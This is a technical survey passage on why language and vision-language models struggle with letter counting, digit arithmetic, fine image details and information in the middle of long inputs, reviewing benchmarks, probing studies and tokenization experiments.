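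A vocabulary is finite, so a model could store the letter counts for every token in a table and add up the counts for the tokens in a word. For Solar Open 2's vocabulary, the table would hold about 5.1 million numbers. Each token would have 26 counts, one for each letter, which would take up 26 of the 4,096 entries in its embedding. Tokenization removes the letters from the input, but a model could still compute the count, at least for words of ordinary length.

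Attention averages values, so it doesn't directly add up the letter counts of a word's tokens. The average number of Rs per token in "str", "aw", "berry" is 1, the same as for a one-token word with a single R. To find the total, the network also has to work out how many tokens the word has.

It is less obvious why training would produce such a table. The next-token loss rarely depends on how many Rs a word contains, and a model can predict "strawberry jam" without information about either word's spelling. Ordinary text does contain some clues, such as typos, rhymes and spelled-out words. The tokenizer provides another by splitting related strings in different ways. Uzan and Pinter cite Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), who attribute much of what embeddings contain about letters to this variation. So a model might learn part of the table, or learn all of it and not use it when asked to count.

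### The dispute over tokenization

Uzan and Pinter built the benchmark CharBench to test the skill on a large scale. They sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a public collection of text and turned them into four kinds of question. They put the questions to seven models released in 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral-7B and two Llama models. The models had to answer with only the number, so they could not spell the word out first.

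| Question | Average | GPT-4o | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a given letter occur? | 77.3% | 89.5% | 61.9% (Llama-3.3-70B) |
| How many different letters are there? | 48.0% | 65.5% | 30.6% (Mistral-7B) |
| Where does a letter first occur? | 43.6% | 64.7% | 20.8% (Mistral-7B) |
| Where does a letter last occur? | 32.4% | 63.1% | 15.9% (Mistral-7B) |

Uzan and Pinter then checked which properties of a question go with wrong answers. When counting a letter, models were wrong more often if the letter occurred many times. The correlation between the true count and a correct answer was −0.31, and the correlation with the word's length was −0.21. The correlation with the number of tokens was close to zero, at −0.05 on average, though one might expect the number of tokens to affect accuracy if tokens were the obstacle.

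The link between accuracy and the true count may come partly from guessing. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answered "1" would often be right. All its errors would fall on words with a higher count, which would produce a negative correlation without any counting. Consistent with this, Uzan and Pinter found that models tend to count too low. Guessing might also explain why Mistral-7B scored 72% on letter counts, ten points above a Llama model ten times its size, but came last on the other three tasks. Even the correlation of −0.31 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in correct answers.

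Tokens matter more for finding a letter's position than for counting letters. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of an error on position questions was the length of the token that contains the letter, with correlations of about −0.25. A longer token has more places where the letter could be. Letter counts for each token are not enough to answer these questions. To find the "b" in "strawberry", a model needs the lengths of "str" and "aw" (three and two letters) and the position of "b" within "berry" (first).

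Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tried to test the tokenization explanation by changing the input. They asked GPT-4o and eight open models how often a letter occurs in each of 500 random words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time and the others between 27.2% and 60.8%. Llama 3 scored 34.6%, although it solved 78.9% of the school mathematics problems in a standard benchmark. They then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters of the word, or bypassed the usual tokenizer and split the word itself into single-letter tokens. Neither change helped consistently, and some models did worse. They concluded that tokenization is not the cause.

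That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Every model tested had been trained on text cut into ordinary tokens, so a word split into single letters was an unusual input. Uzan and Pinter object that this kind of change adds noise and makes the input longer. Sims and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection. When they gave a small model the start of a sentence in the usual tokens, it continued sensibly, but when they cut the same words differently, its continuation was often incoherent. Xu and Ma's result shows that supplying letters when a model answers is not enough, but it doesn't show how well the model would count if it had been trained on letters.

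Xu and Ma have a partial answer to this. They gave the same models film reviews and short messages written letter by letter and asked whether the tone was positive or negative, or which emotion the text expressed. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the models could evidently read text in this form. Xu and Ma also take this as evidence against another explanation, that models lack training on letters. But judging the tone of a review written this way requires assembling letters into words, whereas counting letters in a normal word requires taking the word apart. A model that can do the first can't necessarily do the second, especially since language models are poor at reversing facts.

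Studies that attribute counting errors to tokenization report that separating letters has the opposite effect. In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) found that counting accuracy varies substantially with how the input is tokenized. The Decoder's *AI keeps failing at basic math because of tokenization* describes experiments in which models counted with a chain of thought. Placing spaces or commas between the items improved their results by 13 to 40 percent, and they did best when each letter was its own token. When several letters shared a token, using a chain of thought gave worse results than answering directly.

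Whether a model writes out steps may explain much of the disagreement. A model that goes through a word letter by letter can keep a running count, but only if it can tell where each letter is, which is easy when each letter is a separate token. A model that answers at once has to combine all the letters in a single forward pass, and separating them gives it more items to combine. Xu and Ma tested reasoning as a separate strategy, so their main comparison probably involves mostly immediate answers.

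According to Boman's summary, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that the frequency of a word or token had little effect on letter counting, while string length, the number of tokens and repeated letters mattered more. The finding on the number of tokens differs from Uzan and Pinter's. Longer strings have more tokens, so the effects of length and token count are hard to separate without varying one at a time.

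Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. Players form as many words as they can from seven letters, one of which is required in every word. Answers were scored with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's words that are valid with the share of valid words it found. GPT-5-mini reached 0.76, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.68 and the best Qwen3 model reached 0.34. Within the Qwen3 family, going from 4 to 32 billion weights raised the score by 83%. Their statistical analysis rules out the tokenizer as the reason for that rise.

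The analysis can't rule out the tokenizer as a reason for the gap between families, as Tuck and Verma acknowledge. It also doesn't show that tokens are harmless, since every model in the comparison uses them.

The models failed to find enough of the allowed words, though none of their final answers included a word with a forbidden letter. Between 83% and 91% of human players found "data", "loll" and "acai", for example, but the models missed these words in 94% to 98% of cases. Tuck and Verma suspect that models rely too much on what words usually look like. If they are right, a model that can spell a word can still fail to produce it when a task depends on the spelling.

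### What the network contains about spelling

Researchers can look for spelling knowledge inside a model by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's third letter, from the model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds on words it did not see in training, the vectors contain that information in some form, although the model may not use it.

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, first tested whether four models with around 7 billion parameters can spell. They showed each model a few examples of words written with spaces between the letters, then gave it single tokens of at least five letters to spell. Llama3-8B spelled 94.4% of the tokens correctly, and Amber-6.7B, the weakest, spelled 58.9%.

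The embeddings did not fully encode the tokens' letters. In the three models with large vocabularies, a probe could recover a token's first letter from its embedding more than 80% of the time. The probe's accuracy fell with each later position, much faster than the models' accuracy at spelling out the token. So the models must get the later letters from elsewhere in the network.

Hiraoka and Inui repeated the test at each layer and found that accuracy rose sharply at a certain depth, a little under halfway through the network in Llama3-8B. They interpret this as the point where the model assembles its knowledge of the spelling. Some of the rise is expected, though, because they took the vector from the position just before the model writes the letter in question, after it has written the earlier ones. Near the last layer, that vector has to contain the next letter because the model is about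 to output it.

Spelling out a word divides the work into easier steps. After writing "s t r a w" for "strawberry", the model has to find only the next letter, and the letters so far are in its input. To answer directly how many Rs the word contains, the model has to process the whole word at once. This would explain why a model can spell a word correctly but miscount its letters.

For counts, though, another set of probes found much of the information early in the network. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They asked how often a letter occurs in a word and balanced the questions so that one, two and three were equally likely answers and guessing would score 33%. The base models scored close to that. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", a strategy that would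 do well on unbalanced questions such as those in CharBench. The Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

These models still represented the correct count. At the last token of the word, a linear probe recovered it more than 80% of the time in most layers, for words the probe had never seen. When the probe predicted the count within a single token in Qwen2.5-3B, its accuracy exceeded 90% in the early layers. So the model contains a reasonable approximation to the table of counts, and it combines the entries across the tokens of a word. The probe did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, so some of the information is lost before that point.

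This can be reconciled with Hiraoka and Inui's finding that embeddings contain little beyond the first letter, because an embedding can encode how many Rs a token contains without encoding the order of its letters. Datta and colleagues also looked at layers after the embedding. Hou and colleagues ran a similar probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that information about the letters of a whole word rises steeply within the first two or three layers. This information was clearest for normal words, less clear for misspelled words, and least clear for random strings, which suggests that the model has partly memorised the spelling of familiar words.

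Datta and colleagues then looked for where the model loses the correct count. They applied the model's final output step to the vectors at earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. In the last layers, probability shifted from the correct count towards the model's final answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention layer accounted for about 9 percentage points of this shift and the small network after it for about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last small network accounted for nearly all of the shift, about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that late parts of the model suppress a correct answer in favour of a crude default.

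The size of this effect is uncertain. The average covers roughly 100 questions, all of which the model got wrong, so the wrong answer must be more probable than the correct one by the last layer, and some shift towards it is guaranteed. Other evidence comes from copying internal activity from one prompt into another. In Qwen2.5-3B, one part of the final attention layer consistently made the correct answer less likely. Switching such parts off and checking whether the model counts better would be a more direct test.

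Models with 7 to 9 billion weights showed the same pattern, as did instruction-tuned versions, which scored around 40%. Datta and colleagues take this as a sign that scale does not help. That holds for the range they tested, but GPT-4o scored 82% on Xu and Ma's questions, so larger systems can probably do much better even without special prompting.

### Changing the units

The experiments so far test models trained on ordinary tokens. Sims and colleagues instead changed the tokens during training. Their method, StochasTok, tokenizes the text as usual, then picks tokens at random and splits each into two smaller tokens if both are in the vocabulary. "Example" might become "exam" and "ple", and a later step might split one of these again. At their usual setting, the method attempts 100 splits in a text of 1,000 tokens. The training text therefore contains the same word tokenized in several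 ways in similar sentences, from which the model can learn how the pieces are related.

They trained small models with 50 million weights on the same collection of web text, with the same layers and objective. One had standard tokens and another had random splits. Both trained for 30,000 steps, or about 7 billion tokens if every text filled the model's window. Splitting makes a text up to 10% longer in tokens, so the model with random splits trained on no more text than the one with standard tokens, and may have trained on slightly less.

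After pretraining, Sims and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 10,000 questions, such as which of four words has the most Ns, which ends in "ad" or which is longest, using standard tokens for both. The model trained with random splits quickly reached near-perfect accuracy, while the standard one never reached high accuracy. A model trained with BPE-dropout, an older method that skips some merges at random, fell in between. The models performed about equally well on general language benchmarks. A larger pair with 275 million weights, trained on different web text for about 24 billion tokens by the same calculation, showed a similar gap.

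Sims and colleagues also fine-tuned models on questions about word parts within one range of lengths, then tested them on parts outside that range. The model with random splits answered nearly all the test questions correctly, so it had apparently learned something general about how words are made up. The standard model did markedly worse than it had on familiar lengths.

Sims and colleagues also used CUTE, a benchmark that Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) designed to test how well models understand their own tokens. Twelve of its fourteen question types come in pairs, most of which apply the same operation to letters and to words. For example, one question asks a model to delete every "e" in "there", and its partner asks it to delete every "the" in "the sky is blue". A model that can do only the second understands deletion but has trouble with letters. The other two types ask a model to spell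 a word and to identify a word from its spelling. Sims and colleagues used the eight types that involve letters, with extra questions for fine-tuning, and the model with random splits again did far better than the standard one.

Their experiment with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, separates the effect of the tokens from the effect of more text. They trained the finished model for another 7,000 steps, once with standard tokens and once with random splits, before fine-tuning it on the word questions. The extra training with standard tokens had no effect on how well the model learned the questions, while random splits raised its accuracy considerably. With the 50-million-weight model, further training for at most a tenth of the original number of steps brought accuracy close to perfect.

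This is strong evidence that the form of the input limits what small models learn about letters. Rabe and colleagues' embeddings with built-in spelling support the same conclusion for counting. But random splitting works by giving the model training examples that show a token's composition, so it changes both how the model receives the text and what it can learn from it, and representation and data coverage overlap here. Ordinary tokenization removes information in the original text, and a model has to recover it from the few places where it is still visible.

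How much a model can recover about spelling probably depends on how much text it learns from. Sims and colleagues' standard model learned from a few billion tokens and apparently picked up too little about spelling for fine-tuning to build on. The models that Datta and colleagues probed are up to two hundred times larger and learned from far more text, and their vectors contain letter counts in a usable form. Their larger problem seems to be getting that information into the answer. Changing the tokens might therefore help them less, although Sims and colleagues did not test models of that size.

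A more radical change is to train on bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. In English, one byte is usually one letter, so "strawberry" takes ten positions instead of three, and training requires more computation. Newer designs such as the Byte Latent Transformer (Pagnoni and colleagues, 2025) reduce the computation by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. Sims and colleagues still consider models with ordinary tokens more efficient overall.

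If models fail at letter tasks only because tokens hide the letters, byte-level models should do well at them. Hou and colleagues write that byte-level models still struggle with these tasks, but did not test any themselves. A fair comparison would also have to match the amount of training text, because a byte-level model that sees less text for the same training compute could score badly for that reason alone.

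### The same problem with digits

Numbers are another test of the units, because a tokenizer can group digits arbitrarily. In GPT-4o, "2", "20", "200" and "201" are separate tokens, with the IDs 17, 455, 1179 and 667. The model has to learn separately that "201" is one more than "200", much as it has to learn that "cook" is close in spelling to "book". Hou and colleagues cite two studies, by Singh and Strouse (2024) and Yang and colleagues (2025), in which grouping several digits into one token reduced arithmetic accuracy.

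Sims and colleagues compared four ways of splitting sums of two whole numbers up to 1,000 into tokens, using the same 50-million-parameter model design and the same kind of training examples. The examples gave the digits of each answer in reverse, so that a model could start from the last digit and carry as it went. With one token per digit, the model quickly learned to add almost perfectly. With standard tokens, accuracy rose slowly and steadily, as if the model were learning the sums one at a time. BPE-dropout gave much the same result as standard tokens.

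The model trained on single digits had learned to add only numbers written in that form, and it failed almost completely when the test used a different tokenization. The model trained on random splits also learned quickly, and it answered almost perfectly under all four tokenizations of the question, including three it had not seen in training. Choosing better units can therefore let a model learn a task but leave it dependent on those units, whereas training on varied units can teach it what the different forms have in common.

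These results also bear on Xu and Ma's experiment. A model that learned arithmetic from standard tokens might well fail on single digits, but that failure would not show that standard tokens had caused no problems.

### Spelling out, running code and the models of 2026

Users can get better letter counts without waiting for a model with different tokens. Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o answered all of their counting questions correctly when it reasoned before answering. Fine-tuning on counting and adding worked examples to the prompt were less reliable.

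Xu and Ma found that models specialised in programming were no better at counting letters than the general models they came from, but wrote Python programs that solved the tasks perfectly when asked. A program works on the characters of the string itself, so the model only has to copy the word into it and write out the procedure. Models specialised in mathematics did not count letters better than general ones either, so training on harder problems did not improve this simple skill.

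SubTokenTest, by Hou and colleagues, covers ten kinds of more practical task, such as restoring misprinted text, reading a map drawn in characters and masking part of a phone number. These tasks require attention to individual characters but little reasoning. The main test used 1,700 questions. The table shows exact accuracy on four of the tasks for three pairs of models. In the first two pairs, the second model reasons at length before it answers. The third pair, in the last two columns, is o4-mini at its low and high reasoning settings.

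| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Restore text with altered characters | 70% | 77% | 79% | 91% | 20% | 47% |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30% | 43% | 25% | 40% | 14% | 38% |
| Find diagonal lines of five on a Gomoku board | 30% | 81% | 34% | 94% | 42% | 97% |

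The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5 exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing o4-mini at two reasoning settings is cleaner. The higher setting more than doubled its accuracy on three of the four tasks but made little difference on the keystroke logs, where the low setting was already enough. This suggests that much of the failure comes from limits on what a model can do with the characters in a small number of steps.

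The steps take many tokens. On the Gomoku questions, GPT-5 used about 11,600 tokens while GPT-4 used about 470, and o4-mini used about 13,000 at its high setting and 2,100 at its low one. DeepSeek-R1 once used more than 12,000 tokens trying to split a single row of the board. Some tasks remained hard even with long reasoning. GPT-5 got the exact text right in only 40% of the cipher questions, though its answers were usually close, and it produced properly aligned tables 36% of the time.

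Small models gain much less from reasoning. Hou and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 that had been trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It did worse than the ordinary version on most tasks and scored 0% on several. On one task involving DNA and protein sequences, its results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then declined. A model that loses track of the letters can apparently introduce new errors with each further step.

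Reasoning has a similarly mixed effect in Tuck and Verma's word puzzles. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score by 0.29 on average, mainly because the model gave fewer invalid words, but also because it found more valid ones. Every Qwen3 model also did better with reasoning. But raising the limit on reasoning length did not help all of them further, and the 14-billion-parameter model got worse as the limit rose.

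The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025, and the 2026 study by Datta and colleagues covers only small models. These scores probably understate what the largest systems of 2026 can do, especially when they can reason before answering or run code. There is less reason to expect that the gap between direct and step-by-step answers has closed, since these systems still mostly read text in tokens.

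SubTokenTest presents Gomoku, which uses the same kind of board as Go, as lines of characters. The tokenizer often merges several neighbouring points into one token, which caused DeepSeek-V3 to misread positions. DeepSeek-R1 split the tokens into individual characters in its reasoning and did much better. A Go network has no tokenizer, so it cannot misread a ring of stones in this way.

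## Image encoders that give different pictures nearly the same code

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Most have an image encoder, which turns the picture into vectors, and a small adapter network, which passes those vectors to the language model. Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately before joining them, so the encoder can lose a detail, or the language model can fail to use a detail that the encoder kept.

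### How a picture becomes tokens

LLaVA, an open model that many of the studies below use, scales each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder is also a transformer, but it has no causal mask, and it produces one vector per patch. The adapter converts these vectors to the length the language model expects. The results, called visual tokens, go into the input before the question.

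Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that when the image comes before the question, the causal mask prevents the visual tokens from taking the question into account. The model therefore has to encode the whole picture before it has any indication of which detail will matter.

### What caption matching rewards

LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP learns by matching pictures with captions. For a batch of $N$ pictures, the image encoder produces one summary vector $u_i$ per picture, and a text encoder produces one vector $v_i$ per caption. The training loss is

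$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)},$$

averaged with the same expression for finding the right picture for each caption. The number $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss falls when a picture's vector is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch.

A photo of a dog facing left on a beach might have the caption "a dog on the beach". To pick this caption out from others about cars and cakes, the encoder needs to register the dog and the beach. The direction the dog faces would help only if the caption mentioned it and another caption in the batch described much the same scene with the dog facing right. Both conditions are rare. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan et al., 2025) cites a count in which only 0.2% of the samples in LAION-2B, a public collection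 used to train an open version of CLIP, concern spatial arrangement. Exact counts and positions would also rarely help, because few people include them in captions.

The loss does not penalise an encoder for recording the dog's direction, so some of that detail may survive, but training does little to make it prominent. Both the objective and the data contribute to this, because training would reward the detail if captions described direction and were contrasted with near-identical alternatives.

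### Pictures that CLIP codes almost alike

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures that look different to people but have similar CLIP encodings. To find visible differences automatically, they used DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They then wrote 300 simple questions about the differences in 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

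People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models scored only if they answered both questions in a pair correctly, so guessing between two options would score 25%. Scored the same way, people would get at least 91%, even if every mistake fell in a different pair. Of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. The first LLaVA scored 5.5%. A score that far below chance makes sense if the model receives nearly the same code for both pictures and gives the same answer to both questions, and so gets one wrong.

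Larger encoders of the same type helped unevenly. Tong and colleagues sorted the differences between pictures into nine kinds and had ten CLIP-style encoders match pairs of pictures to pairs of descriptions. The average share of pairs matched correctly rose from 19.3% for the original encoder to 39.3% for the best one. Yet an encoder with 5 billion weights, about twelve times as many as the original, matched 13.3% of the orientation pairs, the same share as the original. Each kind had only 15 pairs, so 13.3% is two pairs, and the scores for single kinds are rough.

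The search selected CLIP's worst cases, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary photos. It also selected only pictures that DINOv2 could tell apart, which matters for the encoder swaps described below.

### Lines, circles and later tests

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested models on drawings of simple shapes instead of photos. Their seven tasks include counting how often two lines cross, judging whether two circles overlap and naming the circled letter in a word. Four leading models of the time averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. The average was 87% for two circles, 57% for crossing lines and 39% for counting overlapping circles in a pattern like the Olympic logo. Some models came close to 100% when the shapes were further apart. The researchers expected people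 to score 100% but did not measure this.

Models have improved since, though not evenly. In April 2026, Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a page that collects benchmark results, listed scores on the same test for two small models: 61.9 for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3-VL and 40.2 for GPT-5 Nano.

BabyVision is a newer test of 388 visual questions that depend as little as possible on language. Adults scored 94.1%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On tasks that involved tracing lines through intersections, Gemini scored 83.3% and most other models scored zero. A limit shared by all vision-language models would not easily explain such a wide gap between models released around the same time.

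Models have also improved quickly, which is evidence against a fixed limit. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which includes some language questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 66% and 84% on three groups of tasks where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 35% and 60%. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

### Lost or unused

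Suppose an encoder $f$ gives exactly the same output for two pictures, so that $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$, and the dog faces left in one and right in the other. The language model works only from that output and the question. Its probability $p$ of answering "left" is therefore the same for both pictures, and its chance of getting both right is

$$p(1-p) \le \tfrac14 .$$

No amount of language data can raise this limit, because the encoder has lost the information that distinguishes the two pictures, and only a change to the encoder can restore it. A better language model might predict more accurately which way dogs usually face in photos, but it still couldn't tell these two apart.

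If the outputs differ at all, the limit no longer holds, and a language model could in principle learn to use the difference. Two outputs can meet Tong and colleagues' threshold and still differ considerably, since vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$ apart. The similarity also compares only the summary vectors, while LLaVA passes the vectors of all 256 patches to its language model. So the pairs show that CLIP gives some visible differences little weight, but not that it discards them.

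Since a Go network's input is the exact board, only unused information could have a counterpart there.

### Reading the encoder directly

Researchers can separate the two cases by training a linear probe, like those that found letter counts inside language models, directly on the encoder's output. A common version averages the patch vectors into one vector $\bar h$ and learns only the weights $W$ and $b$ in

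$$\text{softmax}(W\bar h + b).$$

If the probe succeeds where the full model fails, the encoder has kept the information. Training a second probe on shuffled labels checks that the first isn't just memorising its examples.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues ran this test on the encoders of two small open models. The probes scored at least 99.47% on the two-circle and crossing-line tasks, so in these models, at least, the errors on those tasks arise after the encoder.

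Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, made the comparison across four encoders. They joined each one to the same language model and left the encoder unchanged while training the adapter. One task is to find which of four points in a second picture matches a point marked in the first. The direct method picks the point whose patch vector is most similar to the marked point's, which needs no training. But for judging which of two objects is closer, they trained a separate network to read depth from the encoder. They also gave each full model a blank image to see how it answers without visual information.

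| Task | Encoder | Encoder read directly | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points (guessing: 25%) | CLIP | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| | DINOv2 | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Which object is closer (guessing: 50%) | CLIP | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| | DINOv2 | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching art styles (guessing: 50%) | CLIP | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| | DINOv2 | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

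On the first two tasks, the full models did little or no better with the picture than without it. The information was still readable in the adapter and through most of the language model's layers. Fu and colleagues then trained the encoder, the adapter or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

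Chandhok and colleagues found the same pattern for other skills. With LLaVA-1.5, a probe on the encoder counted one to four objects correctly 93% of the time, while the model's answers were right 81% of the time. For dog breeds, the figures were 92% and 20%. The researchers suggest that the gap comes from too little training on these skills, since only 0.17% of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data concerned dog breeds.

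They draw the opposite conclusion about spatial arrangement, where the probe scored only about 50%, and blame CLIP for losing the information. But in their own results, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 74% of these questions correctly using the same kind of encoder, while a language model without the picture scored about 26%, close to guessing. LLaVA could not have done this if the encoder had discarded the information. The probe more likely failed because it used an average over all patches, which largely removes where in the picture each vector came from. Although a successful probe shows that information is present, a failed one is only weak evidence that it is missing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) gives the same caution about its own averaged probes.

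### How much is lost

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how many errors come from unused information. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 photos. For each wrong answer, they used a probe to check whether the visual tokens supported the right one. The tokens supported the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

A probe can also report evidence that isn't there, so they calculated a lower bound for the share of errors with unused evidence:

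$$1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing once the object is obscured} \mid \text{error})}.$$

Blurring or otherwise obscuring the object shows how often the probe correctly reports nothing when there is little to find. If it often reports evidence even then, the denominator and the bound both shrink. The bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing the model's attention to the right part of the picture also corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't.

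These high shares may not carry over to the look-alike pairs. Captions often mention colour, material and shape, so CLIP-style training favours recording them much more than recording which way a dog faces. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tested this more directly, on a sample with half its images from Tong and colleagues. Probes on the encoders of six models scored 0.86 to 0.91 on images that strongly affected a model's answers, but did worse on images that barely affected them. Some of the detail therefore seems to be missing from the encoder itself, or at least harder to read there.

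*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that language models leave readable visual information unused because they rely on turning what is in a picture into words. The models compared shapes much better when the shapes had names, although probes found enough information for the comparison in both cases. Teaching a model made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. Orientation and exact position are often hard to put into words, so CLIP could learn them less well in training, and the language model could make less use of them.

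### New encoders and new training data

Tong and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding DINOv2 to LLaVA. They either mixed the two encoders' vectors in different proportions or gave the language model interleaved visual tokens from both. The last column shows scores on a benchmark of instruction following.

| Model | Look-alike pairs | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP only | 5.5% | 81.8 |
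| LLaVA, 75% DINOv2 in the mix | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| LLaVA, DINOv2 only | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| LLaVA, both interleaved | 16.7% | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP only | 24.7% | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, both interleaved | 28.0% | 82.7 |

The largest gain came with LLaVA-1.5, which kept CLIP as its image encoder but had a newer language model and about four times as much instruction data. It also used a higher image resolution, but raising the resolution had made almost no difference to the first LLaVA.

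Still, every score but the last is below the 25% expected from guessing. In that range, a model can improve just by ceasing to give the same answer to both pictures, whether or not its answers are right. The last score, 28.0%, represents 42 correct pairs out of 150, too few to rule out guessing. The swaps show that DINOv2 makes the language model respond to differences it had missed, but they are weak evidence that the model interprets those differences correctly. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of six tasks when read directly, but it never produced the best full model.

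Training on the right examples has clearer results. *Img-Diff* (2024) fine-tuned models on pairs of similar pictures in which one object had been replaced. One model with 7 billion weights then beat GPT-4V and Gemini by up to 12 points on Tong and colleagues' test, scoring well above chance. *DepthLM*, presented in 2026, trained a vision-language model to match specialised systems at estimating distances, using ordinary text-based fine-tuning with no change to the architecture or loss. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), models failed to judge the slant of a textured surface until they were trained on the task, although a probe on the visual tokens could recover the slant relative to the line of sight almost perfectly.

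## Position in the text: why the middle is used least

Liu and colleagues found that language models can also fail to use a fact stated in their input when it is in the middle. They tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, placing each question after 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. One passage contained the answer, and a search program picked the others, which were relevant to the question but did not answer it. A model that used its whole input equally well would have scored the same wherever the answer was.

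GPT-3.5-Turbo lost the most accuracy. According to Samaya AI, where some of the researchers worked, its accuracy fell by more than 20% when the passage with the answer moved from first place to tenth. The model scored 88.3% when given only the passage with the answer, so it could usually answer from that passage alone. With no passages, it scored 56.1% from memory, which was higher than its scores at the worst positions among 20 or 30 passages. The prompt may partly explain those lower scores, because it included an instruction to use only the search results, which discourages answering from memory.

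A second test removed almost everything that depends on language. The models received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair appeared, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and the open model MPT-30B did worst when it was in the middle. So the dip was common in 2023 but not universal, even on the same task.

Liu and colleagues found that MPT-30B had the same U-shaped curve even before instruction training. They had considered this training a possible cause because its examples often put the instruction first, which could teach a model to favour the start. The gap between the model's best and worst positions was almost 10 percentage points before the training and about 4 after. Model size mattered more. The Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights favoured only the end of the input, while the versions with 13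 and 70 billion had the U-shaped curve.

They also tested Flan-UL2, in which an encoder without a causal mask reads the input and a second network writes the answer. On inputs within the 2,048 tokens it had trained on, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with position. On longer inputs, its accuracy also followed a U-shape. The small variation on shorter inputs fits the idea that the causal mask causes the dip, although Flan-UL2 also differs from the other models in its training. The U-shape on longer inputs shows that a dip can arise without a causal mask over the documents.

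### Longer inputs and newer models

*HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long inputs, extended the test to 128,000 tokens, with the answer at six evenly spaced depths. The models generally used the most recent text best and did worse with the middle and earlier parts, though some, including Llama-3, still tended to favour the beginning. In long inputs, models often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start, so the curve looked less like a U and more like a slope rising towards the end. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Veseli and colleagues which, according to its title, found that position biases shift as an input approaches the limit of a model's context window.

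Herasimchyk and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each input token influences the model's next prediction in ten open models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B. Tokens near the start and end of the input generally had more influence than those in the middle, with inputs of 256 and 2,048 tokens, both short by current standards.

A position effect therefore persists in fairly recent open models, but its shape depends on the model and the length of the input. None of these studies shows whether the largest systems of 2026 still miss answers in the middle. Scores from 2023 are weak evidence about current systems, since developers have had years to train on long inputs.

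### Deriving the bias from the wiring

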